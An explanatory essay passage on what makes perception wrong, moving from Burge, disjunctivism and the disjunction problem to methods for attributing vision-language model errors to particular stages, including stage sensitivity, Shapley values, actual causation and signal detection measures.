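Tyler Burge argues that perceptual psychology rules out disjunctivism. He relies on what he calls the proximality principle: if a perceiver's psychological make-up stays the same, a given type of sensory stimulation produces a given type of perceptual state, barring malfunction or interference. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, illustrates the conflict with a traveller in a desert who sees an oasis on one occasion, while on another there is only a mirage, but exactly the same pattern of light reaches the retinas both times.

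By the proximality principle, the traveller is in the same type of perceptual state both times. One state is accurate and the other is not, so accurate and inaccurate perceptions can share a type. Disjunctivism, as Burge defines it, denies this. Three claims therefore can't all be true: that the same stimulation can lead to both accurate and inaccurate perceptions, that it always produces the same type of state, and that accurate and inaccurate perceptions never share a type. Burge rejects the third claim, disjunctivism, because he considers it the least well motivated.

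The argument for the principle starts from the fact that many three-dimensional scenes could produce the same two-dimensional image on the retina. Having two eyes helps to distinguish these scenes, but only when objects are nearby. Goldhaber gives the example of a person standing still who, with no landmarks for comparison, can't tell a chair 15 metres away from a larger one 20 metres away. People nevertheless have definite perceptions. Burge explains this by law-like biases in the visual system, which favour one scene over the others that fit the same image. If such biases account for every step from stimulation to perception, the stimulation and the biases together determine what a person perceives.

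In reply, Goldhaber argues that psychologists and epistemological disjunctivists classify perceptual states for different purposes. Psychologists study how stimulation leads to reports and behaviour, and Burge himself says that the notion of warrant, or entitlement to believe, does not appear in psychology. Similarly, one can explain a calculator's electronics without explaining how it gets sums right. An epistemological disjunctivist can accept that the oasis and the mirage produce states of the same psychological type, in which there appears to be an oasis. The disjunctivist need only deny that both states give the traveller the same grounds for believing there is one.

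Goldhaber makes a weaker supporting point when he suggests that research on lightness illusions, in which identical grey patches look different on different backgrounds, conflicts with the proximality principle. Burge states the principle for stimulation over the whole body. The two patches send the same light to the eye, but their backgrounds send different light, so the principle allows the patches to look different.

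Burge and McDowell also disagree about what it means for perception to be fallible. For Burge, it means that any perceptual state, even an accurate one, could have been mistaken in other circumstances. McDowell compares perception to the ability to make free throws in basketball. A player with this ability sometimes misses, but it is still an ability to get the ball into the basket, and a throw that goes in is not one that might equally have missed. Burge answers that a gust of wind could have blown any successful throw off course. That is true if a throw is just the launching of a ball, but false if the successful throw is defined as one that goes in. Goldhaber concludes that neither philosopher has settled the matter and that psychology can't settle it either. *Misfiring* (Subotić, 2023) summarises Goldhaber's view that Burge's assumptions about human rationality virtually force Burge to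 see a conflict with the science.

Goldhaber's defence works better for McDowell's kind of disjunctivism than for the naïve realist's. A naïve realist who denies that experiences of the oasis and the mirage share any important mental type is more vulnerable to Burge's argument. On this point, Goldhaber replies only that perceptual science is too divided to support just one classification. Followers of the psychologist J. J. Gibson, for example, avoid talk of representation.

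Both sides can accept that the traveller will walk towards the mirage just as they would towards the oasis. What the two cases have in common is enough to explain the walk, but explaining why it ends in disappointment also requires mentioning that there is no water.

### What makes a perceptual state wrong

The traveller's experience is wrong only because it represents an oasis. If it represented only a pattern of light, it would be right both times, since the light was the same. An explanation of perceptual error therefore needs an account of what determines what a state represents, and simple accounts imply that error is impossible.

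*Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem* (Altschul, 2015) discusses the standard example of a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at small dark pellets. According to a crude causal theory, a state represents whatever regularly causes it. Flies regularly cause the frog's state, but "fly or pellet" matches the state's causes better because it covers the pellets too. The theory therefore implies that the state represents "fly or pellet", so a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave it its modern form in 1984. It is unrelated to disjunctivism, despite the similar name.

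Dretske's 1981 theory explains what a perceptual state represents by its reliable causes, while Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan appeal to the normal function of the system that produces it. Function looks more promising, because a frog's visual system presumably evolved to help it catch food, and pellets are not food. Fodor replied that function doesn't determine whether the frog's state represents flies or flies-or-pellets, because where pellets are rare compared with flies, snapping at flies-or-pellets feeds a frog just as well as snapping at flies.

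Burge proposes that the frog's state represents a moving body of a certain size and shape, not a fly or a pellet as such. If so, a frog that snaps at a moving pellet of the right size has perceived it correctly, and whatever went wrong came later. Whether the event counts as a perceptual error therefore depends on how the state is described. Altschul adds that the original problem returns in a new form. Someone could arrange a row of stationary objects to look like one moving body, and the theory still has to explain why the state doesn't represent "moving body or row of stationary objects".

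Altschul's own solution relies on a regularity in human surroundings. A blurred boundary between a light and a dark area usually marks the edge of a shadow, while a sharp one usually marks a change of colour or material, and the visual system interprets boundaries accordingly. Altschul imagines Fred, an ordinary person, and a duplicate called Twin Fred, whose species evolved in a world where light behaves differently and sharp boundaries mark shadows. Twin Fred is suddenly moved to Fred's side without knowing it, and both look at a paving stone with a puddle on one corner. Both register the same sharp boundary, but Fred's state correctly represents a change in the surface, while Twin Fred's incorrectly represents a uniform surface in shadow.

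If their states had "or" contents, such as "a change in the surface or a stray shadow", both men would be right. But such contents conflict with Burge's view that a perceptual state gets its content partly from the history of interactions between a species and its home environment. Altschul says the argument works only for those who accept this view. For them, the example shows how far error can depend on matters outside the perceiver, because the two men are duplicates looking at the same stone in the same light, yet only one is mistaken.

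A related question is whether a state represents a distant object or a nearer cause. A fly causes a pattern of light on the frog's retina, and the pattern causes the frog's internal state. This is a difficulty for an account like Dretske's, because the pattern is at least as reliable a cause as the fly, and for an account like Neander's, because one could say the system's function is to respond to the pattern. If the state represents the pattern, the pellet causes no error, because the pattern was on the retina.

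Burge's answer relies on perceptual constancies. *Origins of Objectivity*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains these as capacities to represent something as the same even when the stimulation it causes varies greatly. For example, Goldhaber notes that the black text on a printed page may reflect ten times as much light outdoors as the white paper did indoors, yet the text looks black and the paper white in both places. A state that stays the same while the light changes so much is hard to understand as representing the light.

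The argument is strong, but some features of the stimulation may also stay constant, such as the ratios between the responses of different receptors in the retina. Someone who thinks that perception represents the nearby stimulus could say that it represents those ratios. Burge would reply that animals eat, flee from and mate with whole bodies, so explanations of their behaviour have to refer to bodies.

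### Errors without an internal malfunction

Burge uses the example of a spotlight with an unusually sharp edge shining on a pavement, which makes the lit patch look like a different material. The visual system has treated the sharp boundary as it always does, and in normal surroundings the result would have been accurate. Vision scientists often say that the visual system is working properly in such cases, even though what people see is wrong. Goldhaber cites vision scientists who say this about the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint.

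In the case of a perfect replica, even the stimulation is normal. Suppose a museum visitor looks at a famous vase and then, in the next room, at a copy that reflects light in exactly the same way. If the visitor's eyes and brain are in the same condition both times, every stage of processing will be the same, and the visitor will mistake the copy for the original. No stage malfunctioned, and better eyesight or more careful reasoning from that view would not have prevented the error. The visitor would have needed further information, such as a label or an X-ray.

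The same can happen to a vision-language model. A photograph of the vase and a photograph of the copy could be identical in every pixel. A wrong answer about the copy then counts as an encoding failure in the sense that information is missing, but the encoder need not be defective, because no encoder could recover information that the photograph lacks. Before blaming the encoder, an investigator should therefore check that the input distinguishes the two cases.

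A veridical hallucination is the reverse of the replica case, because a faulty process leads to a correct verdict. A model that answers "red" to every question about a traffic light, whatever the photograph shows, will be right when the light is red. An investigator who treats such a run as an example of sound processing and compares a failed run with it will be misled.

Whether an encoding is wrong also depends on what it is supposed to represent. Suppose an encoder produces the same vectors for wax lemons and real ones, although the photographs differ slightly. This is an error if the encoder is meant to distinguish food from decoration, but not if it is meant only to record shape and colour. For animals, Burge bases the standard on evolutionary history. A network has several possible standards, including its training objective, the labels in its training data and the question a user asks,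 and these can differ. CLIP was trained on captions, so its training may have done little to preserve a detail that captions rarely mention, even if a later user needs it.

### Adversarial images

Researchers can alter a picture of a panda so slightly that people don't notice, but a network that had labelled it correctly then labels it a gibbon. Most people would call this a plain error. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) considers whether networks in such cases respond to noise, to real features of the image that people can't see, or to something else.

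One experiment supports the view that the features are real. Researchers made adversarial images that fooled one network and kept the seemingly wrong labels, so a picture of a panda might be labelled "gibbon". They then trained a second network on these images alone. Although none of its training images were correctly labelled, this network reliably gave the correct labels to ordinary photographs, which it could hardly have learned to do from meaningless noise. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed the fragile features from the training images. Networks trained on the resulting images were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

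A critic objected that the wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so knowledge could have passed from the first network to the second. The researchers agreed but replied that only the features invisible to people could have carried that knowledge. Andrew Ilyas, whose group did the work, told Communications of the ACM that it revealed "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

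A feature can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most humans, and we don't call those perceptions errors. People may also be able to see some of what networks respond to. Volunteers who saw adversarial images and a list of possible labels guessed the network's choice well above chance. One explanation is that the networks never learned to distinguish what something looks like from what it appears to be. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one.

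Buckner adds that some of these features may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know about this Doppler effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself has changed, while one who does can use the change in pitch to estimate the train's speed.

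The same artefact can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. When engineers add smooth waves together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots near the jump. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help time the beats, but it would give someone calibrating a pacemaker a dangerously wrong voltage.

Buckner connects the question to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, and Goodman asked why scientists expect later ones to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had tuned human perception to features worth tracking. Networks have no such evolutionary history, so their features lack this support, though those features may still predict well. One test is to train networks of different designs on the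 same data. A feature that all of them learn is less likely to be an artefact of any one design.

"Gibbon" is the wrong answer for the altered panda by the standard of human labels. But if the features are real, the encoder may have recorded something that is associated with gibbons in ordinary photographs, and the later stages may have used it as they were trained to. The altered image would then resemble the sharp-edged spotlight on the pavement, where someone has made a normally reliable sign misleading.

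## What it takes to call one stage the cause

When a network labels the altered panda a gibbon, a different encoder might have prevented the error, and so might different later stages. The same is true of many errors, so finding a change to one stage that would have prevented the error is not enough to call that stage the cause.

### Stage sensitivity

Boman starts from an experiment. Someone runs a system on many items, changes stage j in a stated way, lets the rest of the network run on, and compares the error rates. The stage sensitivity is the expected error before the intervention minus the expected error after it:

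Δⱼ = E[e(Y, x)] − E[e(Y′, x)]

Here x is an item, Y is the system's answer without intervention, and Y′ is its answer after the intervention at stage j. The function e equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the average over items, and also over repeated runs if the decoding rule is random. A negative value means the intervention made the system worse, but it still counts as sensitivity because the definition requires only a nonzero value.

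Boman warns that a positive value does not make stage j the only root cause. Changing one stage also changes what later stages compute. If a new encoder gives the language model different vectors, any improvement depends on both the vectors and what the language model does with them. The value is also specific to one intervention, and a different change to the same stage might give a different value. If a text model counts letters better when the same word is split into different tokens, its performance is sensitive to the representation, but that alone doesn't show that the original tokens had lost information.

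### When two repairs interact

Suppose engineers can repair a model's encoder, its later stage or both, and they measure these error rates:

| Repaired | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Encoder only | 35% |
| Later stage only | 30% |
| Both | 5% |

Repairing the encoder removes 5 points of error if it is done first and 25 if it is done second. Repairing the later stage removes 10 points if it is done first and 30 if it is done second. Together the two repairs remove 35 points, 20 more than the sum of what each removes alone, so those 20 points depend on making both repairs.

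The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the gain from each repair over the possible orders of repair. The encoder gets (5 + 25)/2 = 15 points and the later stage gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20. The shares add up to the full 35 points because the rule splits the 20 joint points equally.

That is a reasonable way to share credit when nothing favours one order over the other. It doesn't mean that the encoder caused 15 of every 40 errors, and it doesn't predict the effect of any repair, since no single repair in the table removes 15 or 20 points. The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the network. Suppose the later stage consists of a projector and a language model, and repairing one achieves nothing unless the other works too. Averaging over the six orders of three repairs then gives each component about 11.7 points, so the encoder's share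 drops from 15 even though the network and its errors haven't changed.

Engineers can learn more from individual errors. If no repair ever turns a right answer into a wrong one, then of the 40 errors in 100 items, 5 remain after both repairs and between 20 and 25 disappear only when engineers make both. Either fault alone would have been enough to produce each of those 20 to 25 errors. Up to 5 other errors may have needed both faults, so either repair alone would fix them. The four error rates aren't enough to calculate the exact number of these.

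### Repairs to a captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) made such repairs to a photo-captioning system with three separately trained parts. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 candidate captions from that list without access to the picture, and a reranker chose the best match. Paid online workers corrected each part's output, and the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. Workers also judged the final captions for 1,000 images.

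| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so the parts barely interact in the totals. They do interact on individual images. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption got worse after workers corrected the list, because the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's list of activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%, which is a negative stage sensitivity.

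Improving the reranker helped more than improving the detector, although the system's designers had expected the reverse. This doesn't show that most errors began in the reranker, because a repair late in a pipeline can also correct errors from earlier stages. Workers repaired the reranker by picking the best of its top ten captions, and a good choice there can make up for mistakes in the detector or the language model.

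### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A fault is necessary for an error if the error would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the error even with everything else working correctly. Most experiments that disable one part of a network at a time rely on the test for necessity, which lawyers call the but-for test.

The test fails when an effect has two causes that are each sufficient, which philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Neither throw was necessary, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither broke the bottle. In a network, two neurons might each drive a third one close to its maximum. Removing either neuron alone would then change little, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time might conclude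 that neither matters. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point about interventions generally, noting that a part may have a role even if behaviour doesn't change after researchers alter it.

In pre-emption, only one of the potential causes produces the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller counts two effects in language models as pre-emption. Backup heads are attention units that contribute little until researchers disable another unit, and in the "Hydra effect" later layers make up for a disabled earlier one. Researchers may find a backup only after removing the main component, and the more the backup compensates, the more they underestimate the main component's effect.

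It is less clear how often strict overdetermination occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, although redundancy is common. Causes in networks usually have additive effects, so removing one still measurably changes the result.

Experiments in both directions catch more of these cases. A researcher can corrupt a part in a run that goes right, or restore it in a run that goes wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats connections as logic gates to show what each direction misses. If an effect needs all its inputs (an AND gate), corrupting them one by one reveals every input, but restoring them one by one does not. If any one input is enough (an OR gate), the reverse is true. Both directions reveal inputs whose effects add up. Suppose the answer "red" needs both a clear colour signal and attention to the lamp,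 and a failed run has neither. Restoring either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only those tests would wrongly rule out both as causes.

Following a chain of causes one link at a time can also mislead. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker. But the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, fog might weaken a model's colour signal, making the model rely on the stopped cars around a traffic light to reach the right answer, "red". The answer depends on the cars, and the reliance on the cars depends on the fog, but the model would have answered "red" without the fog anyway.

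### The Halpern-Pearl definition

An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, such as one wrong answer, as opposed to a general tendency. The best-known formal definitions come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls them by far the most influential accounts, while noting that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's original. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from the others. One or more facts are then an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

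1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller selection of those facts meets the first two conditions.

Allowing other variables to be held fixed deals with pre-emption. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause. Suppose one attention unit writes "green" to the last position and, in doing so, keeps a backup unit silent. If we hold the backup silent and remove the first unit's contribution, the wrong answer disappears. The first unit is therefore a cause, even though disabling it in an ordinary experiment would let the backup produce "green" again.

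Halpern illustrates overdetermination with a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause. If either was enough, each is a cause under the earlier versions of the definition, but under the 2015 version the two together are the cause and each is only part of it. In the two-repair example, if an error disappears only after both repairs, the encoder's fault and the later stage's fault are therefore a joint cause under the 2015 version. If either repair removes the error, the two faults are separate causes. Neither case has one stage as the sole cause under the definition.

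The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started can turn the lightning from part of a cause into a cause. He says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

An encoder's fault can cause a wrong answer even though it does so entirely through the visual tokens. The state at a cut screens off everything before it, but that doesn't mean the later stages are always the real cause. As Yablo explains in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, between any cause and a later effect there is some intermediate event that screens off the cause. If being screened off disqualified a cause, nothing could cause anything later than itself.

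### How people pick out "the" cause

When several things contributed to an event, people usually single out one as the cause, as when they blame a fire on a spark and treat the oxygen as background. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people choose whatever departed from a norm, which can be statistical, moral or about how a device is supposed to work. In one of their experiments, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. People rated their agreement that each wire caused the short circuit on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black wire. Philosophers showed the same preference.

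Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it points to good repairs. Moving the black wire would also prevent the short circuit, but it would add a second departure from the design, which might cause other problems. In the captioning system, even correcting an abnormal part sometimes caused other problems, because the language model handled the corrected word list badly.

The preference reverses when either factor would have been enough. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, reviews experiments in which people then choose the more usual factor. A measure proposed by Icard and colleagues in 2017 reproduces both patterns:

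strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

Suppose an encoder fault affects 10% of photographs and a language model's bias towards "green" affects 80%, independently of each other. If an error requires both, the encoder fault scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 and the bias scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If either is enough, neither is necessary, so the encoder fault scores 0.1 and the bias scores 0.8. The measure doesn't fit every experiment. When two balls were both blocked and either block would have prevented the outcome, people had no preference between the blocks, although the measure gives the more usual one a higher score.

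Another criterion is proportionality, which for Yablo means that a cause must be specific enough to produce its effect but no more specific than necessary. In his example, a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Citing the scarlet colour as the cause is too specific, because any red would have done, and citing the target's having some colour is too general. James Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) treats this as a matter of degree, so that a causal claim is better the fewer relevant dependencies it leaves out. This avoids an objection from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober. If a function gives 6 for both 3 and 22, it still seems true that an input of 3 caused the output of 6.

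People may also call a stage the cause because it is easy to repair. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that whoever could have avoided a harm most cheaply should count as its cause. Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish their view from his because their criteria don't involve economic cost. Woodward points out that unusual events are not always easy to control, since lightning and a lit match are both unusual but lightning is much harder to prevent.

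### One error, three answers

These criteria can point to different stages for the same mistake. Suppose a VLM calls a red light green. Its encoder has a rare flaw that weakens the colour signal from lamps under orange street lighting. The projector passes the weak signal on as designed, and the language model answers "green" whenever the colour signal is weak, as all models of its family do. An encoder without the flaw, a projector that amplified the colour signal or a more cautious language model would each have prevented the error.

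The encoder is the cause by the standard of normality, because only the encoder behaved unusually. Proportionality favours the language model, because fog, glare or distance could have weakened the signal just as well. Blaming the flaw under street lighting is like saying the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet rather than because it was red. The broader claim that the language model turns any weak signal into "green" covers all these cases. Choosing the language model on this basis requires Woodward's looser version of proportionality. Yablo's principle applies only to more and less detailed versions of the same cause, so it rules out the narrow description of the signal but gives no basis for choosing between stages.

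Engineers who choose the cause by ease of repair may pick the projector. If another company supplies the encoder and retraining the language model is expensive, their cheapest option may be to retrain the small projector so that it amplifies colour. They could reasonably do that while agreeing that the projector had worked as intended. All three answers rest on the same facts about what would have prevented the error, so no further experiment on this network would show that two of them are wrong.

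### Parts that were trained together

Each of these attributions assumes that the stage blamed for the error has a distinct job. This was doubtful even in the captioning system, whose parts were trained separately and passed each other outputs that people could read. The system captioned a photograph with no blender in it "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender with a low score, the language model had written an implausible sentence about it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) concludes that there are "no clear responsibilities or boundaries between the components".

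The objection is stronger for parts that learn together. If training scores only the final answer, the encoder can use any code that the later stages can decode. There is also no blueprint like the one for the two wires, so the only norms left are statistical. Suppose an encoder marks red with +1 and green with −1, but the later stage interprets +1 as green, so every answer is wrong. Reversing either the encoder's signs or the later stage's interpretation corrects every answer, but reversing both makes them all wrong again. Each repair has a stage sensitivity of 100 points, while both Shapley shares are zero, because each repair gains 100 points when it comes first and loses 100 when it comes second. The error rates therefore give no basis for calling either part the faulty one. Joint training would normally prevent such a mismatch, but one could arise when engineers replace a single part.

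The objection doesn't apply to collisions, where a red light and a green light produce the same state at a cut. Whatever the later stages were trained to do, only changing the stages before the cut or adding a path around it can remove the error.

For other errors, an investigator can choose a reference standard. One standard keeps the later stage as it is and requires the encoder to supply something that this stage reads correctly. The encoder fails this standard in the example of the reversed signs. Another standard requires only that a simple probe can recover the colour from the encoder's output. The encoder meets this one, so the error is a use failure. The definitions of encoding failure and use failure use the second standard. Nushi and colleagues add that investigators can draw boundaries between stages even where the designers drew none, provided that people can interpret what passes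 between the stages.

The attribution holds only relative to the standard used to judge each stage, and someone with a different purpose may choose another standard. A standard that people can interpret may also have little to do with how the network works. Nushi and colleagues note that engineers sometimes tune a part to suppress the errors of the part before it. Correcting the earlier part can then make the final output worse, even though it brings that part closer to the standard.

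## Evidence from outputs alone

Companies that offer closed models rarely let outsiders read the models' internal values, so outside investigators usually have only questions and answers. They can use a pattern across many answers to rule out some explanations for an error, though they cannot locate a fault from one wrong answer.

The strongest inference from outputs alone is that a model encoded the information it needed to answer correctly. Suppose a model says "green" when asked the colour of a red light, but correctly answers "Is the light red?" for the same photograph and for many others of red and green lights. If the model receives the image before the question, the visual tokens were the same for both questions. They evidently carried the colour, so the error very probably arose in later processing. Wrong answers don't show that the colour was missing from the visual tokens, even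 if the model fails every question about the light.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements such as whether an object is present, separates an observer's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the observer's readiness to say yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the observer as receiving some amount of evidence in each case and saying yes when it exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies across cases, following one bell curve when the object is present and another, equally wide, when it is absent. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres.

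Both can be calculated from the hit rate H (how often the observer says yes when the object is there) and the false-alarm rate F (how often it says yes when the object is not there):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose a VLM answers the question "Is there a traffic light?" for 100 street scenes with a traffic light and 100 without. It says yes to 90 of the scenes with a light and 40 of those without. Then z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.53 and c is −0.51. The negative c means the model is biased towards answering yes. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which uses these measures to test whether models can recognise individual animals, counts a d′ of 1 as moderate and 2 as strong.

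A model that always answers yes scores 50% on balanced questions without using the image. Its hit and false-alarm rates are both 1, which would make their z values infinite, so the benchmark replaces each rate x/n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). For 100 scenes of each kind, both rates become 0.995, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.58.

A d′ clearly above zero sets a minimum on what the model encoded. In the street-scene example, the answers carry 0.21 bits of information about whether a light is present, out of a possible 1 bit. The question never changes, so this information can only have come from the image, and by the data processing inequality every cut must hold at least as much. A low d′ doesn't set a maximum on what the model encoded, because even a model with an excellent encoder would have a d′ of zero if its later stages ignored the image.

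The formulas also assume that the two curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this on language models' confidence in right and wrong answers and found clearly unequal spreads in every model. Suppose the "present" curve is 1.5 times as wide as the "absent" curve, a ratio within the study's range, and its mean is 1.5 units higher. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 units above the "absent" mean raises the calculated d′ from 1.17 to 1.5, although the evidence hasn't changed. The study also found that temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, affected both sensitivity and criterion. An investigator therefore can't assume that a change in d′ came from the encoding.

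### Answers that are reliably backwards

A shifted threshold can make a model say "yes" too often or too rarely, but it can't make the evidence for "yes" systematically stronger in cases where the right answer is "no". Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, uses this point to interpret a surprising failure by four commercial models to judge whether students or AI models had written short German chat messages. With every wording of the question, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, which a strong bias towards answering "human" could explain on its own.

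The models also rated their confidence, so we can check whether they at least ranked the AI messages as more suspicious than the human ones. We measure this by the chance that a randomly chosen AI message ranks above a randomly chosen human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was mostly above 0.5 for the larger models but ranged from 0.20 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest of the four. Reversing GPT-5.4-mini's ranking would therefore have given better results than chance.

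Information that separated the two groups of messages therefore reached the output. If the test is only whether the information is present, these errors are use failures, and the investigator can establish this without access to the model's internal values. The information may be about a surface feature, such as informality, rather than authorship itself. The investigator also cannot tell from the answers where in the network the reversal happened.

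### Why a shifted criterion does not locate a bias

It is tempting to treat d′ as a measure of perception and c as a measure of decision. If a model says yes too often, on this reading, its later stages are too eager. The algebra doesn't support this. Let the mean evidence be μ₁ when the object is present and μ₀ when it is absent, with spread σ and threshold k. Now add a perceptual bias b, which raises the evidence in every case:

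d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

c = (k − b − ½(μ₁ + μ₀))/σ

The bias does not affect d′, and c depends only on k − b. Raising all the evidence by one unit therefore has the same effect on the answers as lowering the threshold by one unit.

Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* by simulating the Müller-Lyer illusion. Ten simulated observers judged whether lines of 5 or 7 centimetres were long or short. The researchers first made the illusion purely perceptual. Outward tails made lines look about 13% longer and inward tails made them look about 13% shorter, while the threshold for calling a line long stayed at 6 centimetres. The tails changed c but not d′. When the researchers instead moved the threshold and kept perceived length unchanged, they got similar values of c and d′.

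They also point out published studies that made this mistake. In one, two moving discs seemed to bounce off each other more often when a sound played as they met. The sound affected c but not d′, and the experimenters concluded that it influenced decisions, but a change in what people saw would have produced the same numbers.

An exception is a test in which one kind of trial contains no stimulus, because a perceptual bias may then affect only the trials with a stimulus. In that case the bias changes d′, and Witt and colleagues accept that c reflects only decisions. The traffic-light question doesn't meet this condition, because a street without a traffic light still contains brake lights and shop signs. An encoder that makes any red spot resemble a traffic light would raise the evidence for one in both kinds of scene. A blank image comes closer to having no stimulus.

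Even when people detect a faint light in a dark room, researchers disagree about how to interpret their reports. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes an observer who reports the light more often, both when it is present and when it is absent, after the experimenter starts fining them for missing it. Two thirds of the consciousness researchers who answered a question about this case thought that the observer would not experience the light more often.

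*Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that perceptual and decision biases are two unknowns, so separating them requires two experimental conditions and some knowledge of how the biases in those conditions are related. In the Müller-Lyer case, one might assume that the two kinds of tail distort length by equal and opposite amounts, P and −P, while the decision bias D stays the same. If the measured shifts, P + D and −P + D, are 1.0 and −0.6 centimetres, then P is 0.8 and D is 0.2.

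An investigator could ask a VLM "Is there a traffic light?" and "Is this street free of traffic lights?" about the same photographs. A habit of saying yes would push the two verdicts on whether a light is present in opposite directions, whereas a fault in the visual tokens would push them the same way. This works only if the model handles the negative wording as well as the positive one, and Laubrock found that several language models judged negated statements poorly before they were trained as assistants.

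### Noise in sensing and noise in inference

Psychologists have also tried to estimate from people's choices how much of their error comes from sensing and how much from later reasoning. In an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016), people saw striped patches and had to combine the clues given by their tilts to choose the right category. *Noise in Cognition* describes the analysis, which compared people's choices with those of an ideal observer and considered three sources of random error. Sensory noise distorts the perceived tilt of a patch, which affects the evidence for every category together. Inference noise adds a separate error to each category's running total after every patch. Response noise enters once, when the person chooses.

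The experimenters varied the number of clues and the number of categories because the three sources predict different patterns. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference* gives the reasoning for inference and response noise. If each of n clues adds an independent error with variance σ²_inf, and the final choice adds σ²_sel, then

total variance = n × σ²_inf + σ²_sel

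Doubling the number of clues doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Sensory noise also builds up with each clue, but one misperceived tilt shifts all the categories in a linked way, so the number of categories helps to distinguish sensory noise from inference noise.

*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* reports that Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed about 90% of the loss in performance to imprecise inference and the rest to sensing and response selection. Its own visual search task gave a similar figure, 92.6%, when people could look as long as they liked, but only about a third when four items appeared together for 67 milliseconds. The split therefore depends on the task and its viewing conditions as much as on the people doing it. In a related experiment, *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* detected inference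 errors but no sensory or response errors, whether volunteers had taken ketamine or a placebo.

These results depend on the assumed form of the noise. *Noise in Cognition* mentions that people might instead miscalculate consistently, and a model that doesn't allow for this would count those miscalculations as random error. This possibility matters more for neural networks, because a network with fixed weights produces essentially the same scores each time it receives the same input. Only the random choice of words resembles noise, and it corresponds to response noise. Nearly all other errors are consistent miscalculations.

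An investigator can test whether a model's errors come from combining clues by giving it more clues to combine while keeping each one equally easy to see. If the model reads every clue correctly on its own but does worse as more are added, the problem probably lies in combining them, unless the model encodes each image in less detail when it receives many at once.

### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

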